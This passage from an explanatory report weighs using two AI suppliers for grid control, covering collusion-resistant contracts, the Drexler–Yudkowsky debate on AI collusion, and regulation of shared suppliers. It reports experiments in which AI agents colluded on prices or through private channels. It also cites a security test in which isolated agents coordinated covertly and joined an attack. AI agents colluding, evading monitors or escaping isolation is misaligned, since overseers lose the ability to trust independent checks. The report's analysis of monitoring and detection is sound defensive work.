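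Most of the carmakers in one cartel kept a similar silence for years, agreeing not to disclose how much recycled material their cars contained so that buyers couldn't compare them, according to Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel*. The cartel's members also agreed not to pay for recycling old cars. Mercedes-Benz revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of €35 million, according to Inquirer's *EU fines 15 carmakers $495 million over recycling cartel*. But it applied for leniency only in September 2019, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. By then, the recycling agreement in Britain had already ended after 14 years.

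Rewarding employees may be cheaper. An engineer at B who knows about A's defect doesn't receive the millions that B earns from silence, so a much smaller sum could persuade her to report it. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005) argue in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* that rewarding individuals can deter collusion more effectively than reducing companies' fines. They also discuss how such rewards might harm innovation and cooperation and affect staff turnover.

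### What antitrust law forbids and what it discourages

Antitrust law in the United States and the EU bans companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and the carmakers' case shows that this can include an agreement to hide facts about a product. But A and B can each keep quiet without an agreement because each expects the other to retaliate for speaking up, and the law rarely covers companies that merely anticipate each other's behaviour. The operator can fill this gap by writing a duty to report defects into both contracts.

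The same law can discourage useful conversations. If A's engineers find a request that makes their model approve a dangerous plan, B's engineers should hear about it quickly, but a cautious lawyer may tell A's engineers not to talk to a rival. In 2014, American antitrust agencies tried to ease this worry for cybersecurity by saying that companies are unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about threats. An agreement between two AI companies to delay a model or refuse a customer is legally riskier because it limits what buyers can get.

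Authorities have reason to watch what rivals tell each other, because shared information could help them coordinate. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, targeted this kind of sharing. A trade association can also act as the go-between, as when the European carmakers' association organised meetings and contacts for the recycling cartel. The regular meetings on standards that the AI companies promised in the White House accord could give them a similar opportunity to coordinate.

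A and B could lower the risk of collusion by sharing only the technical details of a failure, not prices, bids or customers. They should tell the operator at the same time, because telling only each other would help them hide defects from the operator.

### Contracts that make each supplier fear the other

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents contracts for a client who sends the same computation to two cloud companies and compares the answers. A company can save money by skipping the work and making up an answer, and the client won't notice if both companies make up the same one.

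Suppose the client pays each cloud $10 for a job that costs $6 to do honestly. In the first contract, each cloud puts down a deposit of $40. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the computation for $25. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit, of which $25 goes to the third party and $15 goes to the honest cloud as a bonus. Each cloud then does better by being honest, whatever the other does. The deposit must exceed the cost of the computation plus the third party's fee, a total of $31 here.

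The clouds can get around this with a secret contract of their own. The cloud that proposes it, the ringleader, pays the other a $3 bribe. Each also deposits $60, which it loses to the other if it breaks the contract. Colluding then becomes the best choice for both.

Dong and colleagues counter the pact with a third contract, which protects the first cloud to report it. The informer still sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its $60 and the bribe. It also sends the client the right answer, and the client refunds the informer's lost deposit and pays it a reward.

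| What the clouds do | Ringleader's profit | Other cloud's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Both cheat, with no secret contract | $10 | $10 |
| Only the ringleader cheats, with no secret contract | −$40 | $19 |
| Both cheat under the secret contract | $7 | $13 |
| The other cloud breaks the secret contract and works honestly | $20 | −$41 |
| The other cloud joins the pact and reports it | −$43 | $22 |

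A supplier considering whether to propose collusion can see that its partner would earn $22 by reporting it and only $13 by going along, so it never makes the proposal. In Dong and colleagues' tests, running each contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain, cost less than a dollar.

The result depends on assumptions that don't suit a grid well. The computation must have a single right answer, but two different switching plans can both be safe. The computation also can't be urgent, because the contracts may take time to run. The third party must be honest and able to redo the work. The contracts also treat honest mistakes and cheating alike, so a supplier could lose its deposit over a bug.

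The scheme also assumes that each cloud provider cares only about profit and that no money comes from outside. A saboteur who pays both suppliers to approve a harmful plan breaks the second assumption. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit above any such bribe, but a hostile state could value a blackout at far more than any company would deposit.

The analysis also covers only a single job and leaves repeated dealings to future work. Suppose the clouds could repeat the scheme on every job, and a report would end it for good. The other cloud would compare $22 now and $4 on each later job with $13 on every job. By the condition for silence, it would not report if δ is at least (22 − 13)/(22 − 4), or 0.5. Cloud companies that handle many jobs a week would easily meet that condition.

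An audit can break such a pact. *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing* (2021) reports that Liu and Zhang later found auditing necessary when hired servers may collude, even with a contract that encourages betrayal. In the example, the client could have the third party redo randomly chosen jobs even when both answers match. If it audited more than 12% of jobs, the risk of losing the deposits would make cheating unprofitable even for two clouds that acted as one company. With deposits of $590 instead of $40, auditing just over 1% would be enough.

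### Keeping two servers from pooling their data

Some privacy systems rely on two servers that don't share their data with each other. Suppose three districts use 40, 25 and 35 megawatts, and the operator wants two companies to calculate the total without learning any district's figure. The operator splits each figure into two numbers that look random on their own but add up to the figure, ignoring any thousands.

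| District | Sent to A | Sent to B | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 712 | 328 | 40 |
| Second | 90 | 935 | 25 |
| Third | 333 | 702 | 35 |
| Total, without thousands | 135 | 965 | 100 |

A and B each return one total, and the operator adds them to get 100. Neither company can work out a district's figure from its own column. But if they compare columns, they can work out every district's figure, and the operator sees nothing unusual because the total is still correct.

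Suppliers are harder to deter from comparing their data than from agreeing on a wrong answer. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) adapts Dong and colleagues' contracts to a system that finds the entries that several private lists share. Those contracts can penalize a server that returns a wrong result, but redoing the computation won't reveal that two servers have compared their data. Dong and colleagues left confidentiality out of their analysis.

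Users therefore have to trust the choice of server operators. Apple and Google used such a system during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect statistics from phones that warned people of possible exposure. A nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, ran one server, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has run one server itself and used the same nonprofit to run the other. The two operators in each pair have different motives and reputations to protect, which makes a secret deal less likely. But all three organisations are American, so one government could try to compel both operators in either pair.

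If the grid operator ran one of the two servers itself, the supplier running the other would have nobody to collude with. This protects the operator's data from its suppliers but doesn't protect customers from the operator.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion between AI systems

Even if A and B are honest, their AI systems might coordinate. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent this even among systems far more capable than themselves. He first made the argument in a 2019 report. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and the last column of the table applies them to joint approval by two suppliers.

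| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Two suppliers on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Easier |
| Effect of one refusal | Partial collusion is enough | One refusal ruins the scheme | Harder, because both must approve |
| Similarity | They share histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Depends on the suppliers |
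| Communication | They can exchange messages freely | Only limited information passes between them | Depends on the operator |
| Dealings | They are repeated and visible | Each decision stands alone | Easier, unless the systems keep no memory |
| Knowledge of the situation | They share it | They lack it | Probably easier |

Drexler argues that good engineering already tends to make collusion harder. A buyer who wants reliable answers will use several different systems to propose plans and several others to criticise them, and any one critic can expose a deception. Developers can also run a fixed model on each problem separately, so that it has no memory of earlier problems and can't return help it received on them.

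Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this underestimates very capable systems. He says it is presumptuous to expect human rules to stop twenty systems much smarter than people from cooperating if they would all benefit. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. People couldn't take part in this arrangement because they can't predict the systems well enough. Conflicting goals wouldn't help much, because two systems could still gain by working together against the people who might switch them off. In his view, only exactly opposite goals might give one of them a reason to stop cooperating, and nobody knows how to reliably build systems with such goals.

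Drexler replies that examples of arrangements that fail to prevent collusion don't refute him, because he claims only that some arrangements succeed. He also rejects the picture of AI systems as minds with lasting goals of their own, since a system can be extremely good at one task without having such goals. He accepts that a buyer must sometimes treat copies of a single model as one source of information.

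The risk of collusion depends largely on whether each system decides independently whether to take part. Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of refusing to join a scheme, and one refusal is enough to expose it. If the checkers decide independently, a scheme survives one checker 90% of the time but twenty only about 12% of the time. If they always make the same decision, it survives 90% of the time however many there are. Drexler expects variety in training and tasks to keep the decisions independent, while Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to reach the same conclusion despite their differences.

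Others in the debate agree with Drexler about large, carefully designed groups of varied systems, but with Yudkowsky about two systems facing each other without constraints. They expect collusion between two such systems to become almost certain as the systems grow more capable. On this view, two suppliers are too few. The operator could add checkers trained for different tasks and rely more on calculations whose correctness doesn't depend on an AI system. A colluding pair could still choose a bad plan for the power-flow calculation to test, but couldn't change the calculation's result.

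Yudkowsky accepts that people could keep less capable systems from cooperating, so Drexler's precautions could still work for the systems an operator can buy now. Yudkowsky's warning applies more when the operator keeps the same arrangement while both suppliers upgrade their models.

### What experiments have found

Keppo and colleagues had AI agents set prices in a simulated market. Two identical agents, based on an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and told to value future profit, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. When both agents were told to value only profit in the current round, prices stayed competitive. This fits the repeated-game condition and supports Drexler's advice to have a system treat each decision separately.

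Some differences between the agents weakened the collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one agent was patient and the other was not, and 7% above when one couldn't see the other's past prices. Pairing a language model with a simpler program that learns by trial and error kept the two from settling on a shared price. But a weaker second system is not a safeguard by itself, because a large and a small language model still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, with the large one leading and the small one following.

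Adding agents helped less than it appears from the headline figures. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47, but the competitive price would fall with more sellers. The last column adjusts for this by applying the study's demand formula to each number of sellers.

| Agents | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
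|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The five agents colluded more loosely, never settling on a shared price, but they still charged well above the competitive level. Three agents colluded more successfully than two. Each result comes from only ten runs, and setting a price is a different task from checking a rival's plan, so adding a third supplier to a grid may not increase collusion in the same way.

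*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation more directly. Teams of AI agents shared out hospital resources, software jobs or meeting times. The researchers gave two agents in some teams a private channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. With ordinary instructions, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates in 11 of 19 models. The researchers call this unprompted collusion, but about half the models would show some gain by chance, so the evidence is weak. When the instructions told the pair to put its own interests first, it gained an advantage in 15 of the 19.

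Agents also sometimes used their messages to plan collusion but then acted properly, or gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. An operator who monitors only messages or only actions could miss one of these. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

Agents have also coordinated on a much larger scale. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during a security test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

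All of those agents belonged to one developer, and most of the teams in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments ran on a single model. Coordination may be harder between models from rival developers because their training differs, or it may be easy because they share a language and were trained on much of the same public text. An operator shouldn't assume either when connecting the two systems.

### Telling coordination from similarity

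Two systems can approve the same bad plan without colluding, because models from different companies often share blind spots and models acting as judges tend to favour models that resemble them. Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause matters little to consumers, who pay the higher price either way. The cause does matter to the grid operator, because the remedies differ. Choosing a less similar supplier reduces shared mistakes, while limiting the systems' communication and memory reduces coordination.

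The operator can borrow the control group from Nakamura and colleagues' experiment. It would collect 100 known unsafe plans from A's system and show each to B's system twice, once with A's full explanation and once as a bare list of lines to open. If B's system approves 30 of them both times, a shared blind spot is the more likely cause. If it approves 50 with the explanation and 30 without, something in A's text is changing its judgement. That could be a hidden signal or an ordinary argument that sounds convincing. Rewording the explanation would help distinguish the two, because it should preserve the argument but may destroy a signal.

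This test can't detect the kind of collusion that worries Yudkowsky most, in which each system predicts the other without exchanging messages. B's system would approve the same plans with or without the explanation, just as it would if it shared a blind spot with A's. The pattern of failures could still provide a clue, because shared blind spots should appear mostly on hard or unusual requests. If both systems approve a dangerous plan that each would normally reject easily, the operator has reason to suspect something other than a mistake.

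## Does the whole system become safer when every user has two suppliers?

A second supplier can make each user safer while raising the chance that all of them fail together. If many grid operators rely on the same two suppliers, a failure at one sends its users to the other, which may collapse under the extra load. Enough spare capacity removes most of this danger. European and British financial regulators now oversee some of the technology companies that many firms share, but still let each firm choose its own suppliers.

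### One operator's risk and everyone's risk

Suppose 100 grid operators buy AI, half only from supplier A and half only from supplier B. Each supplier fails 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each operator is then without AI 1% of the time, but all 100 are without it only when both suppliers fail at once, which happens 0.01% of the time.

Now every operator signs a second contract so that it can switch. When one supplier fails, its 50 users move to the other and double its load, and the surviving supplier overloads 10% of the time. With p for the chance that a supplier fails and h for the chance that the survivor then overloads,

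P(all down) = p² + 2p(1 − p)·h = 0.01% + 1.98% × 10% ≈ 0.21%

Each operator's downtime falls from 1% to 0.21%. But now whenever one operator loses service, the others do too, so all 100 are down together for about 18 hours a year, up from less than one hour.

If the harm grew in proportion to the number of operators affected, standby would be better, because on average far fewer are down at any moment. On a grid, the harm probably grows faster, because a region in trouble can't draw power from neighbours that are in trouble too. Standby turns a tenth of the failures that hit half of the operators into failures that hit everyone, and prevents the rest. It therefore does more harm than good only if losing all 100 operators is more than ten times as bad as losing 50. In general, standby breaks even when losing all the operators is 1/h times as bad as losing half of them, however reliable the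 suppliers are.

No single operator has a reason to make this comparison. If the other 99 have a standby and one operator stays with A alone, that operator is down about 1.1% of the time, slightly more than before, because B's users can now overload A. Adding a standby would reduce its downtime to 0.21%.

The comparison also depends on whether the operators all started with the same supplier. If all 100 had used only A, they would have been down together 1% of the time, and adding B would have reduced both risks. Adding a standby supplier raises the systemic risk only when the operators were already divided between suppliers.

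### What spare capacity changes

The chance of overload matters most in this example, and it depends on how much spare capacity each supplier keeps.

| Arrangement | Each operator is down | All are down together |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier each, no switching | 1% | 0.01% |
| Standby, survivor never overloads | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Standby, overloads 1% of the time | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Standby, overloads 10% of the time | 0.21% | 0.21% |
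| Standby, overloads 50% of the time | 1% | 1% |
| Standby, always overloads | 1.99% | 1.99% |

If each supplier can carry twice its normal load, keeping the second supplier on standby reduces each operator's risk a hundredfold without raising the systemic risk. But if one supplier fails and the remaining one overloads half the time, each operator's risk is no lower than before, and every failure now hits all of them at once.

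The example also assumes that an overload cuts off everyone, including B's original customers. B could prevent this by turning some of A's users away. Suppose it has room for ten more operators and refuses the other 40. If A does the same, all 100 are down together only 0.01% of the time, as before. Each operator's downtime falls only to about 0.8% if places are given out at random. B might therefore do better to give priority to the operators whose networks supply the most hospitals.

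A contract that reserves capacity at B helps only if B has not sold the same reserve to others. B could sell its ten spare places to 50 operators. Each operator might test its standby on a different day and find that it works, but if A failed, all 50 would need those ten places at once.

This also assumes that the suppliers fail independently. If the failure correlation were 0.4, a divided group of operators would all be down together about 0.41% of the time even without standby, and standby would raise that only to about 0.52%. The more alike the suppliers are, the less systemic risk switching adds.

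If all 100 operators use joint approval instead, the stoppages it causes, 1.99% of the time, affect all of them at once. However, joint approval does not increase the systemic risk from harmful plans. Suppose every operator faces the same difficult request during a storm. Whether the group is divided or uses joint approval, all 100 operators get a harmful plan only if both suppliers' systems fail on that request. If only one system fails, half of the operators in a divided group get a harmful plan, while none do under joint approval.

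### Banks that diversify in the same way

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed a similar trade-off in banking. When banks spread their investments, each one becomes less likely to fail, but a systemic crisis becomes more likely.

Suppose one bank lends only to farms and another only to shops. In a given year, each kind of lending has a 90% chance of no losses, an 8% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its loans. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

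If each bank instead lends half its money to farms and half to shops, a 15% loss on one kind of lending costs it only 7.5% overall, and it survives. It fails only if one kind loses 40% or both lose 15%, and the chance of that is 4.6%. But the two banks now hold the same loans and always fail together, so the chance of losing both rises from 1% to 4.6%.

Wagner concludes that full diversification is no longer best when a crisis brings costs beyond those of the separate failures, and that the best amount may be very low. The argument also covers insurance between banks, which is the closer parallel to standby, where users of a failed supplier draw on the other supplier's capacity.

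*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) examines what a regulator should do about this. Each bank wants the mix of assets that makes it safest, but scattered failures do much less harm to the economy than many at once. A regulator can let each bank protect itself or make banks differ from one another, which leaves each somewhat less safe. Beale and colleagues suggest encouraging banks to diversify in different ways, so that they keep some of the benefit of diversification without becoming alike.

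Grid operators could do the same if they had four suppliers to choose from. Four suppliers make six possible pairs. If the operators spread themselves evenly over them, a failure at A sends its users to three suppliers instead of one, and each remaining supplier's load rises by a third instead of doubling. If A and B fail together and the other two can handle the extra load, only the sixth of operators that chose that pair lose service.

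The drawback is that some operators must use weaker suppliers. If C and D each fail 2% of the time, an operator that relies on them would lose both 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.01% for A and B, leaving overload aside. If operators chose for themselves, they would all choose A and B.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Banks that hold the same assets are vulnerable to the same shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even without a shock. They studied employers that rank applicants using either a shared algorithm or their own judgement. Even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one employer alone, hiring across the group can get worse when they all use it.

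In a small example, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. A human recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm does slightly better, ranking her first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second works from the same ranking and repeats the first firm's mistakes, which a separate ranking would sometimes correct.

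| What the firms use | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use human recruiters | 41% | 41% | 82.5% |
| First uses the algorithm, second a recruiter | 44% | 40% | 84% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

"First" and "second" in the table are only names for the two firms, since chance decides which hires first. Each firm does slightly better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

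This mechanism depends on firms competing for the same applicant, whereas one grid operator's good switching plan doesn't stop another from having one. The incentive is still similar, because each operator picks the supplier that looks best for itself and ignores the effect on the rest. Operators also do compete for spare capacity when a supplier fails.

Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they measure different harms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares the best total result a group could achieve with the total when everyone chooses selfishly. In the example above, that ratio is 84 to 80, or 1.05. The paper proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves other models of monoculture open. A measure of total hiring quality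 is also of little use to grid operators, whose main worry is a rare day when everything fails together.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) looks at who bears the mistakes. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independently, 1% are rejected by both. If the lenders use the same system, both reject the same 10%. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people. Results for systems that shared an underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Similarly, every available supplier's system could fail a small mountain network with an unusual layout if all of them had been trained mainly on large, flat regions.

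### How financial authorities oversee shared suppliers

Finance has gone further than most industries in regulating this kind of dependence. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 53% of the "high-materiality" systems at UK financial firms, those that matter most, now include AI from outside companies (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

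The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep registers of their contracts with technology providers. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) used those registers to identify critical providers, based on how many important functions depended on each company and how easily firms could replace it. By July 2026 they had designated 19, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The first list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

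Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* explains that a lead overseer can demand information from a designated company, investigate it and inspect its premises. It can also recommend changes. If the company doesn't deal with the risk, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. If every firm that left A moved to B in the same week, such an order could cause the overload it was meant to prevent.

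The British regime began later. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Three regulators jointly oversee them, but only for the services the financial system depends on. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Verdict, *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI companies too (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

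The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national authorities but cannot make binding rules. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI examined firms' reliance on a small number of providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI, which its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls a "menu". The last practice covers outside suppliers, including concentration and business continuity. The FSB published final guidance on 15 October, with stronger advice on human oversight of AI agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

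The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, addressed the systemic risk more directly in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

### Can a regulator make firms choose different suppliers?

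DORA and the British regime for critical third parties both let firms choose their suppliers, and neither gives regulators an express power to spread a sector's firms across different ones. Under DORA, before a firm signs a contract for an important function, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one provider and weigh alternatives such as using several. It also needs an exit plan. DORA's preamble rejects strict caps on firms' exposure to technology providers, to protect freedom of contract.

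In July 2026, the European authorities set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. Their statement created no new legal duties for the companies that supply these models, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026).

In Britain, firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and making their own contingency plans, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The regulators have broad powers to write rules for banks and might be able to use them to limit the sector's reliance on one pair of suppliers, but they have not set such a limit.

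Exit plans drawn up separately can recreate the standby problem. If 50 banks use A and all their plans name B as the replacement, each plan may look sound to the bank that wrote it. An authority that reads the plans together can see that B would have to take on all 50 at once.

Incident figures can hide the same problem. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, and about 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). That average could come from unrelated faults on different days or from a few events that hit many firms at once. An outage of TARGET Services, which settles payments between euro-area banks, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal both produced many reports that year.

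Regulators could use their existing powers to reduce the chance of overload, even if they can't make firms choose different suppliers. British regulators already require designated providers to test their resilience. They could ask B to show, in a joint exercise, that it can take on A's financial customers at short notice, or turn some away, without failing its existing customers. Extending the exercise to grid operators would require an energy regulator with similar powers, and the exercise would have to include every industry that relies on B as its standby. If banks, hospitals and grids all plan to move to B, a test that covers only banks will overstate B's spare capacity.

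## What does a second supplier cost, and has it paid off in other industries?

A second supplier roughly doubles the work of connecting and testing AI, and it can add delays, data risks and arguments about responsibility. Other industries have had mixed results. NASA paid two companies to build spacecraft for its astronauts and trusts only one of the spacecraft with a crew, but that one brought home two astronauts who could not return safely on the other. On airliners, a second type of flight computer has kept control when the main type failed. American nuclear regulators care more about whether a backup works differently from the main system than about who makes it.

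### What each arrangement costs

Buyers have published little about what it costs to have two AI suppliers do one job, so this section mostly uses worked examples instead of measurements.

Under any arrangement, the operator has to connect both systems to its control room, test them, and retest each one whenever its supplier changes the model. If each supplier releases four new versions a year, the operator has eight to test instead of four. Under joint approval, it also has to retest the pair each time, because A's new version may share mistakes with B's system that the old version didn't.

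Even when the standby is idle, the operator pays B to reserve capacity and keep its copy of the grid data current, and may still end up with a weaker model in an emergency. If the standby is to take over after errors as well as outages, the operator also needs a test that detects bad output, as in recovery blocks. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites a 1985 experiment that tried recovery blocks on a naval command system. The recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures (74%) but made the program larger and slower.

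The main ongoing drawback of joint approval is false alarms. Suppose A's system proposes 50 plans a day, 1% of them harmful, and B's wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. With a failure correlation of 0.4, B's system stops a harmful plan about once every three days and a safe one about once a day. If both systems improve until only 0.1% of plans are harmful, but B's still rejects 2% of the safe ones, engineers will see about 33 false alarms for every real one and may start to overrule B's system out of habit. The ratio was lower in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, where the published counts imply about one false alarm for each wrong answer that a second program would have stopped.

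A rejection can also lead to deadlock. If A's system keeps revising a plan and B's keeps rejecting it while a line overheats, an engineer has to decide, and she may not have time to study both sides.

Protecting the grid data also costs more. Under standby and joint approval, both suppliers hold all the data, so the operator has to check security at two companies. Under split knowledge, the operator has to build and guard the software that joins the two halves.

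Two suppliers may also leave work to each other, as theorists have warned about joint audits. Suppose either supplier could spend $3 million on ice-storm tests that would prevent an expected $5 million in damages. A supplier that was solely liable would pay for the tests. If the two shared the liability equally, the tests would save each of them only $2.5 million, so neither would pay for them.

### NASA's two spacecraft

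After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz, at up to $90 million a seat, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an article by NASA's inspector general. In 2014, NASA's Commercial Crew Program awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing Modify Starliner Contract* (2025) explains that NASA wanted "dissimilar redundancy" in case one company fell behind or had to stop flying. The companies designed separate capsules and launched them on different rockets.

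SpaceX and Boeing were both years late, and NASA bought six more Soyuz seats for $490 million while it waited, its inspector general reported. SpaceX began regular flights in 2020. In 2019, the inspector general had estimated that a seat would cost about $55 million with SpaceX and $90 million with Boeing, assuming four astronauts per flight, according to Space Daily's *Audit criticizes NASA for payments to Boeing in human spaceflight program*. The inspector general also criticised NASA for paying Boeing up to $287 million extra without asking SpaceX about alternatives. Boeing objected to the report.

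Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Sunita Williams, on 5 June 2024. They expected to spend about eight days at the station, but the propulsion system developed problems as they docked. After weeks of analysis, NASA decided Starliner was not safe enough to bring them back. It landed empty on 7 September, and they came home in SpaceX's capsule in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

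In February 2026, NASA put Starliner's crew flight test in its most serious category of mishap (NASA, 2026). Jared Isaacman, the agency's administrator, said the "most troubling" failures were in NASA's own decisions and leadership, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* summarises the inspector general's June 2026 audit, which found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. NASA had accepted unrealistic schedules and had not used its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator.

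By then the two contracts had grown to more than $8 billion. NASA (2025) still calls dissimilar redundancy essential, but it has cut Boeing's firm order from six flights to four. That left Boeing's contract worth about $3.7 billion, or up to $4.5 billion with options, which implies at least $3.5 billion for SpaceX. Boeing has also lost more than $2 billion of its own money. SpaceX had completed 12 missions by June 2026, while NASA is unlikely to certify Starliner for crews before 2027. In *NASA's IG*, a blog post critical of Starliner, Zimmerman (2026) reports that NASA ordered three to six more crewed flights from SpaceX in May. Zimmerman doubts that Starliner will ever carry a regular crew.

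Whether the second contract paid off depends on which company NASA would otherwise have chosen. If it had hired only Boeing, it would have had to keep buying Soyuz seats. The 48 seats on twelve four-person flights would have cost $4.3 billion at Soyuz's highest price, compared with about $2.6 billion at the price estimated for SpaceX. NASA would have saved most of what it paid Boeing if it had hired only SpaceX, and so far it would have lost little.

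The second contract therefore protected NASA against choosing badly. It has done less to give NASA a backup, because NASA has never had two certified American spacecraft at once. If each of two companies has an independent 60% chance of delivering a working product, the buyer has an 84% chance of getting at least one but only a 36% chance of getting both. Adding a third company with the same odds would raise the chance of getting at least two to about 65%.

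NASA has had similar trouble elsewhere. It hired two companies to make new spacesuits, but one, Collins, left in June 2024 after NASA had paid it $37 million and received no hardware, according to Exterra JSC's *NASA OIG*. In 2016 NASA hired three companies to carry cargo to the space station. Sierra Space has yet to fly its vehicle, and the other two, SpaceX and Northrop Grumman, now launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX's crew capsule also uses the Falcon 9, so a fault that grounded the rocket would stop all three American vehicles now serving the station.

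Switching to SpaceX was cheap because the company was already flying. NASA paid it only $17 million extra to bring forward flights planned for Starliner. Wilmore and Williams could also wait safely for months, whereas a control room that loses supplier A in a storm may need supplier B within minutes.

### Flight computers at Airbus and Boeing

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with two types of flight-control computer, which came from different manufacturers and used different processors. Each computer has one channel that sends commands to the control surfaces and another that monitors them, and the two types use four different programs in all. If the channels disagree by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects and another takes over. The A320 uses a form of joint approval inside each computer and standby between computers.

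The two types of computer also have different specifications. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write that the main type runs the elaborate functions, while the secondary type does less and is therefore more robust. They report that this difference has helped twice in service. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both main computers overheated because their batch contained a component that could not tolerate the temperature. The secondary computers took over.

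Airbus still developed all four programs to the strictest civil software standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution.

Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has three identical flight computers. Each contains three lanes that do the same calculations on different processors, and a different compiler translates the code into instructions for each processor. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for the lanes, but other accounts describe a single program shared by all three. Either way, the hardware and compilers provided most of the diversity.

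Boeing's reason came from an earlier airliner project, the 7J7, on which separate teams wrote the software. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence beyond repair. The answers linked the teams, which is the kind of fault leak Avizienis warned about. Boeing was also short of time. It abandoned a "conservative development strategy" to meet its delivery date, and the final version of the key software arrived 11 months late, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995).

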